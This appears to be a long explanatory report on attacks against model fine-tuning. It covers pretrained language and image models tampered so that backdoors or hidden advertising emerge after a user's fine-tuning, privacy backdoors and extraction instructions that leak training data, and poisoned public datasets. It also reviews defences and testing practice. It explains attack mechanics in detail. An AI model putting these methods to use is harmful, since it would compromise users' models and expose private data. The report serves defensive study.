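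The control also shows how an attacker could escape blame. A user who notices that their fine-tuned chatbot has become less safe may reasonably conclude that this is a normal side effect of fine-tuning. They could check by fine-tuning a copy of the model from a trusted publisher on the same data, but few would think to do this.

Tampering reduced some of the models' general abilities. The 3-billion-weight Llama model fell from 56.7% to 42.7% on a programming benchmark and from 68.5% to 56.4% on school mathematics, although it improved on a set of science questions. Phi-2, which was tampered with to insert advertising, lost about ten points on the same science questions. Someone who compared the scores with the official release's would probably notice these losses. But an attacker can hide them by offering something the official model lacks. Gloaguen and colleagues first improved a Llama model's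 Galician, a language that most models handle poorly, and then planted the advertising. The resulting model scored 48% on a Galician benchmark, compared with 42% for the reference model, and after fine-tuning up to 92.3% of its replies contained advertising.

### When the user trains differently

The researchers describe the attack as robust to the user's choices, and their figures support this for the length of training. The small Llama model still advertised in 31.1% of its replies after 10,000 steps on medical questions, compared with 43.6% after 2,000. Other changes weakened the attack far more. Doubling the learning rate cut the advertising rate to 0.6%, and reducing the learning rate to a fifth cut it to 4.8%. With a LoRA adapter, the advertising rate was 8.8% after training on medical questions, 3.6% after mathematics and 0.2% after programming.

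Gloaguen and colleagues reasonably argue that an attacker doesn't need to succeed every time. If 1,000 people fine-tune a tampered model and only one in 20 uses settings that activate the attack, it still affects 50 of them. But for a single user assessing their own risk, the low success rates matter as much as the high ones.

After the user trained on a medical dataset, the advertising rate was 40.1% if the attacker had rehearsed on general instructions, but only 2.1% if the attacker had rehearsed on that same medical dataset. This contradicts the usual assumption that attackers do better with data close to the user's. In these tests, users couldn't protect themselves by keeping their data secret.

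### An image attack that needs a good guess about the task

Knowing the task helps the attacker much more on images. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on image encoders with a backdoor that works only if the user fine-tunes the encoder and the image contains a trigger. The attacker must guess the kind of task and collect a proxy dataset that includes the class they want the model to output.

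The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of the encoder on the proxy data, then searches for a faint pattern that has little effect on the original but pushes the copies towards the target class. Next, they train the encoder on the proxy task and the backdoor together. Finally, they train it not to respond to the pattern, while changing the rest of the model as little as possible. This suppresses the backdoor without erasing it, and the user's fine-tuning brings it back.

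The better the poisoned encoder had learned the real task, the more of the backdoor tended to survive fine-tuning. The researchers found this by comparing saved versions of the encoder that responded about equally well to the trigger but differed in how well they had learned the task. They suggest that when the encoder has learned the task well, the backdoor relies on the same features as the user's task, so training on that task is less likely to overwrite it.

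In the satellite test, the user sorted images into 45 classes, and the attacker's trigger was meant to make the model label any image as a car park. With ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the trigger worked on 0.01% of images before fine-tuning and 87.1% afterwards. With CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, the success rate rose from 6.1% to 60.4%. Accuracy on clean images was above 92% in both cases.

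Earlier methods did badly on the same satellite images. Jin and colleagues adapted Gloaguen and colleagues' attack to images, and with ResNet-50 it was active in 97.3% of cases before fine-tuning and 22.4% afterwards, the reverse of what the attacker wants. With CLIP it ended at 2.0%, about what guessing among 45 classes would give. NeuBA's success rate fell from about 98% to below 10% on both encoders. The latent backdoor's success rate was below 3% both before and after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues ran all the attacks themselves and had more reason to tune their own, but the gaps are so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of them.

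The gap nearly disappeared in one of the pathology tests, where the attacker wanted the model to classify tumour tissue as healthy. With ResNet-50, the new attack scored 97.8% and two older ones scored 97.3% and 97.4%. These figures overstate the effect of all three attacks, because about half the images already show healthy tissue and count as successes even if the trigger does nothing. A stricter measure counts only images that the trigger moves from another class into the target class. By this measure, the new attack scored 71.8% on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data, and the best older one scored 63.3%.

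The attack can work even when the proxy dataset differs from the user's. When the attacker used one collection of satellite images and the user another, the stricter success rate with ResNet-50 was 87.5%. In a test on digits, the success rate was 55.3% with 3,000 proxy images, even though the user trained on about 200 times as many.

The attack failed almost entirely when there was a larger mismatch between the attacker's and the user's images. The attacker prepared an encoder with photographs of house numbers, and the user fine-tuned it on handwritten digits. Both datasets had the same ten classes, but the stricter success rate was 0.04%, compared with 45.2% when the user fine-tuned on house numbers instead. The handwriting model classified 99.4% of clean digits correctly, so poor training doesn't explain the failure. The attacker has to guess what the user's images look like as well as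 what they show.

### What happened to seven defences

Jin and colleagues also tested seven published defences on the satellite task. Some look for signs of a backdoor, one rejects suspicious images, and others try to repair the model.

| Defence | Approach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Looks for a small pattern that pushes images into one class | Flagged none of five published models and one of five fine-tuned models, but named the wrong classes |
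| DECREE | Looks for a small pattern that makes the encoder's outputs alike | Flagged no models |
| Fine-pruning | Switches off neurons that are inactive on clean images | Cut attack success to 20.1%, but also cut accuracy to 61.7% |
| MIMIC | Retrains the encoder to imitate a reference encoder | Cut attack success below 4% at first |
| DeDe | Rejects images that it can't reconstruct well | Rejected 79% to 89% of clean images |
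| MARTINI | Reconstructs a trigger and retrains the model to ignore it | Left attack success at 99.9% and cut accuracy to 62.0% |
| CLIP-Inspector | Looks for triggers in CLIP models and repairs the model | Flagged all five poisoned models and cut attack success to 2.2%, with accuracy at 95.1% |

CLIP-Inspector was the only clear success, and it works only on CLIP models. All five models in its test were poisoned, so the test didn't measure how often the tool wrongly flags clean models.

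A repair that looks successful may also not last through further fine-tuning, even on clean data. Pruning the fine-tuned model badly damaged its accuracy, and the natural remedy is to train it a little more on clean data. This restored the accuracy but raised the attack's success rate from 20.1% to 47.6%. After MIMIC, further clean training brought the rate back up to between 6.7% and 47.5%, depending on which model the defender repaired and whether they had a truly clean reference encoder.

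### Users who change only a small part of the model

Some users freeze the model's weights and train a small addition instead. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacks users who train a *visual prompt*, such as a border of pixels around each image. Training changes the border until the frozen model gives the right answers for the new task. This poses the same problem for anyone who tests the model first, although it isn't fine-tuning in the strict sense.

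The attacker alternates between training a border, as the user later will, and training the model to respond to a trigger when that border is present. With ResNet-50, the trigger then succeeded on 96.9% to 99.2% of images across three tasks. In a smaller version of the network, tested without a border, the trigger produced the target class 0.1% of the time, the same rate as in an untampered model.

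The poisoned model was also more accurate on clean photographs. With a border, it classified 91.0% of them correctly in one task, compared with 51.6% for the untampered ResNet-50. The attacker had included 5,000 clean images from the same dataset in its training, so it had already learned the task. A user who compared the two models on accuracy alone would choose the poisoned one. In a more realistic test on the smaller network, the attacker used a different photo collection with similar classes. The trigger still worked on 97.6% of images, but the advantage in accuracy disappeared. When the attacker used photographs of faces instead, accuracy on the user's ten classes dropped to 11.5%, low enough for any user to notice.

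Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* adds that two of the six defences in the study rated every poisoned model as clean, while a third caught the larger models but missed most of the others. Security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems. The attack depends on the user following the provider's instructions for matching the new classes to the model's original ones.

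*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rates. Its attack on CLIP also simulates the user's training, with ImageNet, a large public photo collection, as a proxy for the user's data. The users in the experiment trained LoRA adapters on five other datasets, with only 16 images per class. On all five, the trigger's success rate rose from below 1% before this training to above 99% after it. The poisoned models passed seven detectors. When the user trained every weight, the success rate was still 96.5%.

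The researchers say that the attack needs no knowledge of the user's task, but the experiment doesn't fully support this. The attack targeted the first class in each dataset, and an attacker who knows nothing about the task can't know what that class is. The results are better evidence that the attacker needs no sample of the user's data. They are also hard to reconcile with those of Jin and colleagues, who found CLIP harder to attack than ResNet-50 and needed a proxy close to the user's task. Their comparison did not include this attack, and differences in the amount of training data may explain part of the discrepancy.

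### How far the results reach

Gloaguen and colleagues tested no model larger than 3 billion weights, because every step of the attacker's training includes a rehearsal, and longer rehearsals need more compute. Small models are still a realistic target, since the typical download is smaller than any they tested. At this size, compute is hardly an obstacle. Tampering with the 1-billion-weight Llama model took three and a half hours on one data-centre processor. Poison-then-Hide took between half an hour and six hours on a single graphics card, and BadBone took about eleven and a half.

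These results don't show whether larger models are easier or harder to attack. In the comparison by Li, Liu and colleagues, the success of attacks on fine-tuned language models varied greatly between models and didn't rise steadily with size.

A related attack has already worked on somewhat larger models. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) prepared language models of up to 8 billion weights to misbehave when a user compresses them or merges them with another model. They tested four models, three harmful behaviours and 13 ways of changing a model. In 137 of the 156 combinations, the behaviour appeared in at least 20% of test cases after the change. Many people who fine-tune a model also compress the finished model to save memory, so this attack could affect them.

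### Testing again after fine-tuning

A clean test result applies only to the weights tested. Users therefore need to test the model again after fine-tuning, and again if they compress it or merge it with another. The tests should cover more than the user's own task. A model fine-tuned to answer medical questions may do well on a medical test and still insert advertisements into answers about travel.

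The user has to read more replies when the behaviour is rarer. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, users who trained an adapter on medical questions would see an advertisement in 8.8% of replies, so a sample of 50 would contain at least one about 99% of the time. Users who trained an adapter on programming would see one in only 0.2% of replies, so a sample of 50 would contain none about 90% of the time. For behaviour that also appears in untampered models, such as compliance with harmful requests, the user also needs a comparison, ideally a trusted model fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings.

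Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest deliberately disturbing the weights before fine-tuning, as a quick check for hidden behaviour. When they compressed the small Llama model to 4 bits per weight, its advertising rate rose from 0.3% to 91.8%. Adding enough random noise to the weights raised it to 99.1%. Milder changes, such as compression to 8 bits, had no such effect. The check takes little compute and could save a user from fine-tuning a bad model. But the researchers tried it only on this model and behaviour, and an attacker who expects it could try to train the model to pass, so it can't replace testing the model after fine-tuning.

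Even a thorough test after fine-tuning can miss a backdoor that also needs a trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues built a version of the Llama model designed to advertise only if the user's question contains a certain word. After fine-tuning on programming examples, it advertised in 68.1% of replies when the question contained the word and 0.1% when it didn't. The image attacks all need a trigger too. A user who tested the poisoned satellite model on ordinary images after fine-tuning would see 92.9% accuracy and no sign of a problem.

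## Experiments on models built to leak the user's fine-tuning data

The attacks described so far change how the fine-tuned model behaves, but an attacker can also prepare a model that stores some of the user's data during fine-tuning. Training changes the weights in response to the data, so the bicycle team's finished weights contain information about its 1,000 private messages, even if the team trains on its own computer and never uploads the messages. Once the team publishes the model or opens it to queries, other people can try to extract that information. A tampered model can leak whole messages, compared with the small amount of information that ordinary fine-tuned models leak.

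### How one unit can store one example

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, start with a single unit of a neural network. The unit multiplies each number in its input *x* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

*h* = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*).

During training, the unit receives a number *g*, the rate at which the network's error rises as *h* rises. If the unit is active, the gradient on its weights is *g* times *x* and the gradient on its bias is *g*. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the exact input, *x*.

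Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.5) and *g* is 4. The gradient on the weights is (0.8, 2.0) and the gradient on the bias is 4, so dividing the first by the second gives the input, (0.2, 0.5). If the input were a photograph with thousands of pixel values, the same division would return the photograph.

The attacker sees only the finished model, not these gradients. But the simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from each parameter. With a learning rate of 0.05, the two weights fall by 0.04 and 0.10 and the bias falls by 0.2. The attacker knows the values they published, so they can work out these changes. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change then cancels out the learning rate.

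This works only if no other example activates the unit. If a second input, (0.6, 0.1), also has a *g* of 4, the gradients add up to (3.2, 2.4) and 8. Dividing them gives (0.4, 0.3), the average of the two inputs. After hundreds of updates, the result would be a meaningless blend, so the unit has to switch off after its first capture.

The update that stores the example can also switch the unit off. If the unit has captured an input *x̂*, its total for any later input *x* falls by

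η*g*(*x̂* · *x* + 1),

where η is the learning rate. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the part in brackets is at least 1, so a large positive *g* pushes the total below zero for every later input. The unit then outputs zero, receives no further gradient and keeps the stored example until training ends.

The attacker can make *g* large by amplifying the unit's output later in the network, but the sign of *g* depends on chance. The user's new output layer starts with random weights, so when the unit activates, its amplified signal overwhelms the others, and the network confidently predicts whichever class has the largest random weight for that signal. If the prediction is wrong, *g* is positive and the unit switches off. If it is right, *g* is negative, and the unit stays active and usually corrupts what it has stored.

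With *C* classes, the prediction is wrong with probability of about 1 − 1/*C*. That is 90% for a ten-class task, so 64 ideal units would capture about 58 inputs. In a two-class task, such as the bicycle team's scam filter, about half the units would fail.

"Ideal" means that each unit responds to some example in the dataset but almost never to two in the same batch. For 2,500 messages in batches of 32, each unit should respond to more than 0.04% of messages and far fewer than 3%. This range is wide enough that an attacker could probably set the thresholds with a proxy dataset. In the experiments, Feng and Tramèr used the user's own data but set the thresholds loosely, so that about ten examples could activate each unit, to imitate an attacker who has to estimate.

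### What the researchers recovered

The first test used a small network with 64 of these units and 10,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Most of the recovered pictures were indistinguishable from the originals. The failures came from units that never switched off and from units that captured two pictures at once.

Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, are harder to attack because they process text as a series of words or word fragments, so separate units would tend to store single words from different sentences. The researchers solved this by giving all the words in a sentence a shared signature and building groups of units, one for each position, that respond to the same signature.

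One experiment used BERT, fine-tuned to sort 5,452 questions into 50 classes. In one run, the attack recovered 16 pieces of text, 13 of which contained a complete training question, sometimes followed by a few stray words. Those 13 questions are about a quarter of one percent of the dataset. The attack also recovered recognisable greyscale versions of photographs from ViT, a transformer for images. The attacker can't choose exactly which examples to capture, but can make a unit more likely to respond to inputs that resemble a chosen example.

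The tampering made ViT less accurate. To make room for the extra units, the researchers removed four of its 12 blocks of layers and part of its internal representation. After fine-tuning on photographs in 101 classes, the tampered model's accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 95.0% for the original model. A user who compared the two would notice the drop, although an attacker could hide it by starting from a larger model.

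In a transformer, a unit that fails to switch off can also ruin the whole model, so the researchers used fewer traps than there were classes and reported only runs in which the model stayed usable. By that rule, a two-class scam filter could hold only one trap. The attacker could plant more by publishing a ready-made scam classifier, if the team kept the classifier's output layer. The attacker could then make sure that the model misclassifies captured messages.

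The attacker needs the finished weights to read the stored examples, so the user has to publish the model or lose a copy of it. Feng and Tramèr also recovered a picture from the small network using only queries, fewer than 10,000 of them. They varied one input value at a time to find the point at which the unit switched on. This method requires an interface that accepts arbitrary numbers and returns detailed scores, which a public message form doesn't do. They did not extend it to transformers.

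### Finding out whether a record was in the data

*Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024), a separate paper with the same main title, studies an attacker who already has a record and wants to know whether the user trained on it. This attack, called *membership inference*, can do harm when being in the dataset is itself sensitive, as with the records of a clinic that treats one disease.

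A model usually makes smaller errors on examples it has trained on, and membership inference relies on this difference. The attack makes the difference larger. Before publishing the model, the attacker trains it on the records they are targeting, along with ordinary data to preserve its quality. With CLIP, this training increases the model's error on the target records, and the user's fine-tuning then reduces it mainly for the records in the user's dataset. This worked less well on language models, so the researchers instead trained those to memorise the targets. Fine-tuning then reinforces the model's memorisation of the records in the user's data, and it gradually forgets the others.

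The table shows the percentage of records in the user's data that the attacker could identify while wrongly flagging 1% of the records that weren't in it.

| User's fine-tuning data | Untampered model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.6 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 18.8 | 50.3 |
| Encyclopedia text with personal details added | 4.9 | 87.4 |
| Clinical notes with invented patients added | 2.4 | 93.3 |

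The figures for text are high partly because, in the encyclopedia experiment, the researchers put each set of personal details into the data ten times, and models memorise repeated text more easily. But the attacker could also identify 66.4% of the personal records from the same source that the attack had not targeted.

Even a 1% false alarm rate can leave the attacker unsure whether a person they identify is in the data. If the attacker checks 10,000 people and 100 of them are in the data, a success rate of 87.4% gives about 87 correct identifications and 99 false ones. The attacker can be more confident if they already have reason to suspect that a particular person is included.

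The attacker needs the model's confidence scores as well as its text. When the interface revealed only the five most likely next words and their scores, the attacker could still identify 44.8% of the personal records. Training a LoRA adapter reduced the share of records identified from 87.4% to 32.6%, and compressing the base model to 4 bits while training the adapter reduced it to 4.9%. Models trained in these two ways also predicted ordinary text slightly worse.

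A user who compared models before fine-tuning might prefer the tampered one. Its prediction error on clinical notes was 1.42, compared with 5.01 for the untampered model, because the attacker had already trained it on similar notes. *PreCurious*, a related attack, also exploits the user's wish for a well-trained model. According to the survey *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024), the attack prepares a model to overfit private data quickly but makes training appear complete later, so the user trains for longer and the model memorises more.

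### Extracting customers' messages through a chat window

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, extracted training data from chatbots using only the text of the chatbots' replies. They targeted the *queries*, the user's side of each exchange in the fine-tuning data. For the bicycle team's second model, which writes replies to customers, the queries would be the customers' emails.

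Developers often train a chatbot to predict the whole exchange, including the query, and the training library that the researchers used does this by default. The model therefore memorises some of the queries, but they are hard to extract through an ordinary chat interface. To get round this, the attacker trains the model, before publishing it, to respond to a special instruction by repeating a query from its training data that begins with a given word, or by reporting that it has seen none. At first the model repeats the attacker's own queries, but after the user fine-tunes it, the same instruction produces the user's queries.

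The researchers tested four models with 3 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples from one of two datasets. In the practical setting, the attacker had to guess the queries' opening words from public data, which wasn't difficult because the 50 most common opening words covered 88.5% of the queries in one dataset and 96.4% in the other. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word. In the ideal setting, where the attacker knew all the opening words and how many queries began with each, the attack recovered 94.9% of the queries from the largest model.

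The attack might still work against the bicycle team even though customers' emails often begin with "Hello", which gives the attacker little information about the rest. A version of the attack that doesn't use opening words recovered 41.3% of the queries from a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, compared with 39.6% for the standard version.

In the practical setting, the attack sampled 2,000 replies for each opening word, or 100,000 for 50 words, and in the ideal setting it needed about a million requests. A small business that limits or monitors requests would have a good chance of interrupting an attack this large, but the experiments did not limit requests.

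The attacker also has to separate real queries from invented ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models real opening words, the overlap between an output and the closest real query, counted from the first word, averaged between about 20% and 50%. Outputs that recur across many samples are more likely to be real.

### Attempts to stop the extraction

One possible defence is to ask the model for its training queries and check how many it outputs. With a plain request similar to the attacker's instruction, Zhang and colleagues extracted 26.7% of the queries from a tampered Qwen model, compared with 4.6% from an untampered one, which would be a clear warning. But when the attacker's instruction was a string of nonsense, the plain request extracted only 6.2%, while the nonsense string extracted 35.9%.

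More fine-tuning made the leak worse, because the model had more chances to memorise the queries. The overlap rose over ten passes through the data, but more slowly after seven or eight. Training a LoRA adapter instead of fully fine-tuning the Qwen model made little difference, with an overlap of 30.6% compared with 29.8%. Compressing the finished model to 8 bits didn't reduce the leak either. Adding 1,000 examples of refusals to harmful requests made a Llama model refuse 11.9% of the extraction attempts, up from 1.8%, but the attacker could overcome this by asking more often.

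The most useful measure for a small team is to train the model only on the replies. The model still reads the queries, but training no longer rewards it for predicting them. This cut the overlap from 29.8% to 5.2%, below the 13.4% for an untampered model trained on whole exchanges. The researchers did not report how it affected the quality of the model's replies. Training only on replies doesn't protect private details that appear in them, such as a customer's address repeated by an employee.

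### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee that adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any result of training by at most a factor of *e*^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. An ε of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7, while an ε of 8 allows a factor of almost 3,000. Developers sometimes accept values as high as 8 because more noise makes the model less accurate, and because they expect a real attacker to learn much less than the guarantee allows. The guarantee is calculated for a worst case in which one example changes a weight that no other example affects, and the attacker sees every update.

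Feng and Tramèr showed that an attacker can come close to the worst case while seeing only the finished model. They planted a unit that responds to a single target record, so that certain weights receive a gradient only if the record is in the data. Without DP-SGD, the attacker can tell with certainty whether the user trained on the record. With DP-SGD and an ε of 8, they calculated that the attacker could still reach an ε of about 5.8, which is about 72% of the maximum and corresponds to a factor of about 300. The target therefore had little privacy even though the guarantee held.

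The experiment used a small image network in which the user trained only the last layers. The result undermines the argument that a loose privacy setting is safe in practice, though it doesn't show that every model fine-tuned at an ε of 8 leaks this much. A user who doesn't trust the model's publisher should assume that the attacker can learn as much as ε allows.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, DP-SGD stopped the extraction of queries even at very loose settings. On mathematics problems, it reduced the overlap from 50.9% to between 0.9% and 1.3% for values of ε from 4 to 100. This attack relies on the model memorising text in the ordinary way, which DP-SGD's noise prevents. It wasn't designed to exploit the worst case, so its failure at an ε of 100 doesn't mean that setting is safe.

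The model's accuracy on the mathematics test also fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, and training took about 1.5 times as much time and memory. Small datasets make the loss of accuracy worse because the noise is averaged over fewer examples. A team with 2,500 messages may have to choose between a setting loose enough to be risky and a model too inaccurate to use.

### Comparing the three attacks

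| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What they learn | How certain they can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr | The finished weights, or detailed queries for a very small network | A few dozen complete examples at most | High if the recovered text or picture is clear, though some are blends |
| Wen and colleagues | Queries that return confidence scores | Whether a record they already have was in the data | Limited by false alarms |
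| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary chat queries, in very large numbers | Up to about three quarters of the queries in practical settings | Mixed, because invented queries appear among the real ones |

For a small business with a public chatbot, query extraction is the most serious of the three threats, because it can expose most of the customers' messages even if the business never publishes its weights. The first attack matters more to users who share their models, as many people on model hubs do. Membership inference reveals the least new information, but revealing that someone is in a clinic's records may be enough to harm them.

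### Adapters, optimisers and later work

Feng and Tramèr tested reconstruction only with full fine-tuning and plain SGD. Most people fine-tune transformers with Adam, an algorithm that rescales each weight's update using running averages of its past gradients. If a unit receives a single gradient of (0.8, 2.0) on its weights and 4 on its bias, Adam changes all three values by nearly the same amount. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change would then give about (1, 1) instead of (0.2, 0.5). An attacker might find a way to work around this, but the published attack doesn't.

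LoRA also makes these attacks harder. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) explains that the matrices LoRA trains usually have no activation function after them, so they can't respond to one example and ignore the rest as the units above do. The paper's attack recovers data from LoRA training, but only in *federated learning*, where many users train a shared model and send their gradients to a central server. A malicious server sees those gradients and can alter the adapter in every round. Someone who trains alone and shares only the final adapter gives an attacker much less to work with.

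*From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes another attack on federated learning, and *TriShield* (2026) presents a defence against it. Before training, the user checks the received adapter for nearly identical rows and unusually uniform biases, which the attack needs. The check takes little compute, but it targets one known design, so an attacker who stores data differently could pass it.

Attackers can also increase leakage without tampering with the model. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, added 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 that other people had contributed. This raised the share of training questions they could recover almost word for word from a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from 2.38% to 8.84%. In their tests, the attack also outperformed Zhang and colleagues'. These rates aren't comparable with the 76.3% figure, because Furukawa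 and Oprea fine-tuned for three passes instead of five and sampled fewer replies.

Random strings, such as passwords and access keys, are harder to extract with tampered weights because they are rare and don't follow predictable opening words. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead hid the attack in the code that comes with a model, and recovered over 98% of such secrets after LoRA training (*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*).

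## Experiments on poisoned public datasets

Fine-tuning on a poisoned dataset can compromise a sound model, because the model learns whatever the dataset contains. Poisoned data takes effect through the user's training, so it doesn't have to survive that training as poisoned weights do. The attacker only has to get some rows into a dataset that the user will choose, and past any checks by the dataset's makers and the user. For the bicycle team, the rows at risk are the 2,000 public messages.

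### How a dataset can change after publication

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because storage costs, copyright and privacy rules make it hard to distribute the pictures themselves. Each user downloads the pictures from the original websites, and whoever controls a website can replace its pictures after the dataset's makers have checked them. Domain names are leased, so if an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and serve a different picture from the old address.

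Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that, by spending $60 on expired domains, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, or of the larger COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is roughly 40,000 images. Older lists had more of their images on expired domains: 6.48% of PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, compared with 0.71% of LAION-400M, from 2021. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which an attacker could buy for less than $1,000.

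The researchers then bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the possible harm, they trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 pictures replaced, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in the intended way 60% of the time. They trained that model from scratch, which the bicycle team could never afford to do, but people who fine-tune often use smaller collections drawn from these large lists.

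To look for signs that someone had already done this, Carlini and colleagues also searched for domains whose owner and images had both changed. They found one such domain in a dataset of 3.3 million images, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They examined a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

Checksums can catch this kind of change. A checksum is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. With a secure method such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. The makers of a dataset publish a checksum for every picture, and the user's download program discards any picture that doesn't match. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the makers of six datasets adopted this method.

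Harmless changes to an image also break the match. Of the 3.3 million images in the dataset mentioned above, 2.9 million were still online five years after the original download, but only 1.1 million still matched. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A strict check would therefore discard about 60% of the images still online. More tolerant fingerprints ignore small changes, but an attacker can design an image to match one.

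A matching checksum shows only that the user has the same file that the makers had. If the file was already poisoned when they calculated the checksum, it will still match. This can happen with the many text datasets that use Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which copy the articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied can get the edit into the snapshot, where it stays even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia didn't block the attacker's accounts or limit their edits.

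Small text datasets are usually a single file on a model hub, so attacks that use expired domains don't apply. The uploader can still replace the file, but users can guard against this by pinning one version. Neither pinning nor a checksum helps if somebody put malicious messages in the first version.

### One correctly labelled picture

Each row of a small dataset has more influence on the result than a row of a large one. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) froze a pretrained image encoder and trained only a new final layer to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 photographs. Adding one altered photograph to the training set was enough to make the classifier mistake a particular fish for a dog. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 target pictures they tried. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of only 0.2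 percentage points, from 99.5%.

The altered photograph looked like a dog and was labelled "dog", so a person checking the labels would have approved it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of attack *clean-label*, meaning that a human would judge every poisoned example to be correctly labelled.

Let *f* be the encoder, *t* the target picture of a fish and *b* an ordinary picture of a dog. The attacker looks for a picture *x* that minimises

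‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖².

The term with *f* measures how far the encoder's output for *x* is from its output for the fish. The term with β measures how far the pixels of *x* are from those of the dog. A good solution looks like the dog to a person, but the encoder gives it nearly the same output as the fish.

Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, with dogs near (1, 4) and fish near (4, 1). The target fish is at (4.0, 1.0) and the altered dog is at (3.9, 1.1). To classify the altered dog as a dog, the new layer has to move the boundary between the classes until (3.9, 1.1) is on the dog side, and the target fish will almost certainly end up there too. With only two numbers, so would many other fish. The encoder in the experiment produced 2,048 numbers, which allowed the new layer to misclassify the target fish with little effect on the others.

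The perfect success rate depended on the small dataset. The final layer had more weights than there were training pictures, so it could fit every picture, including the altered one. Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting 100% on other tasks. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tried the same method on a dataset of 50,000 pictures in ten classes. It succeeded in only 15% to 35% of trials, even with 500 altered pictures.

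The attacker needs to know the encoder, which is easy to guess if it is a popular one, and the exact input they want the system to get wrong. They don't need the rest of the user's data. A fraudster could meet both conditions, since they write the scam message themselves. But the attack relies on changing pixels by amounts too small to see, and words can't be changed by such small amounts. The result is a reason for caution with small datasets in general, but it doesn't show that one message could defeat the bicycle team's filter.

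### When the user trains every layer

Shafahi and colleagues found that an attack using a single altered picture failed when they trained the whole network. The early layers adjusted until the encoder's output for the altered dog picture again resembled its output for other dogs and differed from its output for the fish. They needed 50 altered pictures, each containing a faint trace of the target, to reach a success rate of about 60% on one pair of classes.

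Later attacks were more effective. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) reports a 26.75% improvement over the best earlier method when the user fine-tunes the whole network. The correctly labelled poisons in *MetaPoison* (Huang and Geiping, 2020) worked both in fine-tuning and in training from scratch. They also worked on network designs the attacker hadn't seen, and on a commercial service in which Google trains the model for the customer. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), the effect of the 2018 method fades if the user later retrains the network on new, clean data.

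Full fine-tuning is less well studied than these papers might suggest. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) tests poisoning with a frozen encoder and with training from scratch, but not with full fine-tuning, and several later studies adopted its test conditions.

Average success rates also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a strong attack against 100 pictures of aeroplanes, with 1% of the training data poisoned and the network trained from scratch. The average success rate was 79%. More than half of the attacks succeeded in every trial, but about one in six succeeded less than 40% of the time. Pictures that an untampered model classified correctly throughout its training were the hardest to attack. The success rate was 47% for these pictures and 94% for those whose classification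 changed during training. This pattern did not hold on a dataset with 200 classes and few examples of each.

An attacker who can choose the target will therefore do better than the average. For example, it is probably easier to use poisoned data to keep a scam message from being detected if it barely resembles a scam. Users can likewise give extra scrutiny to inputs on which the model's predictions are unstable.

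### Whether the number or the share of bad rows matters

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that for backdoors, the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their percentage of the dataset. Researchers usually report the percentage. If that were what mattered, large datasets would be safer, because the attacker would have to supply more rows.

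Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models were trained on more text, as is normal, so the largest got over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

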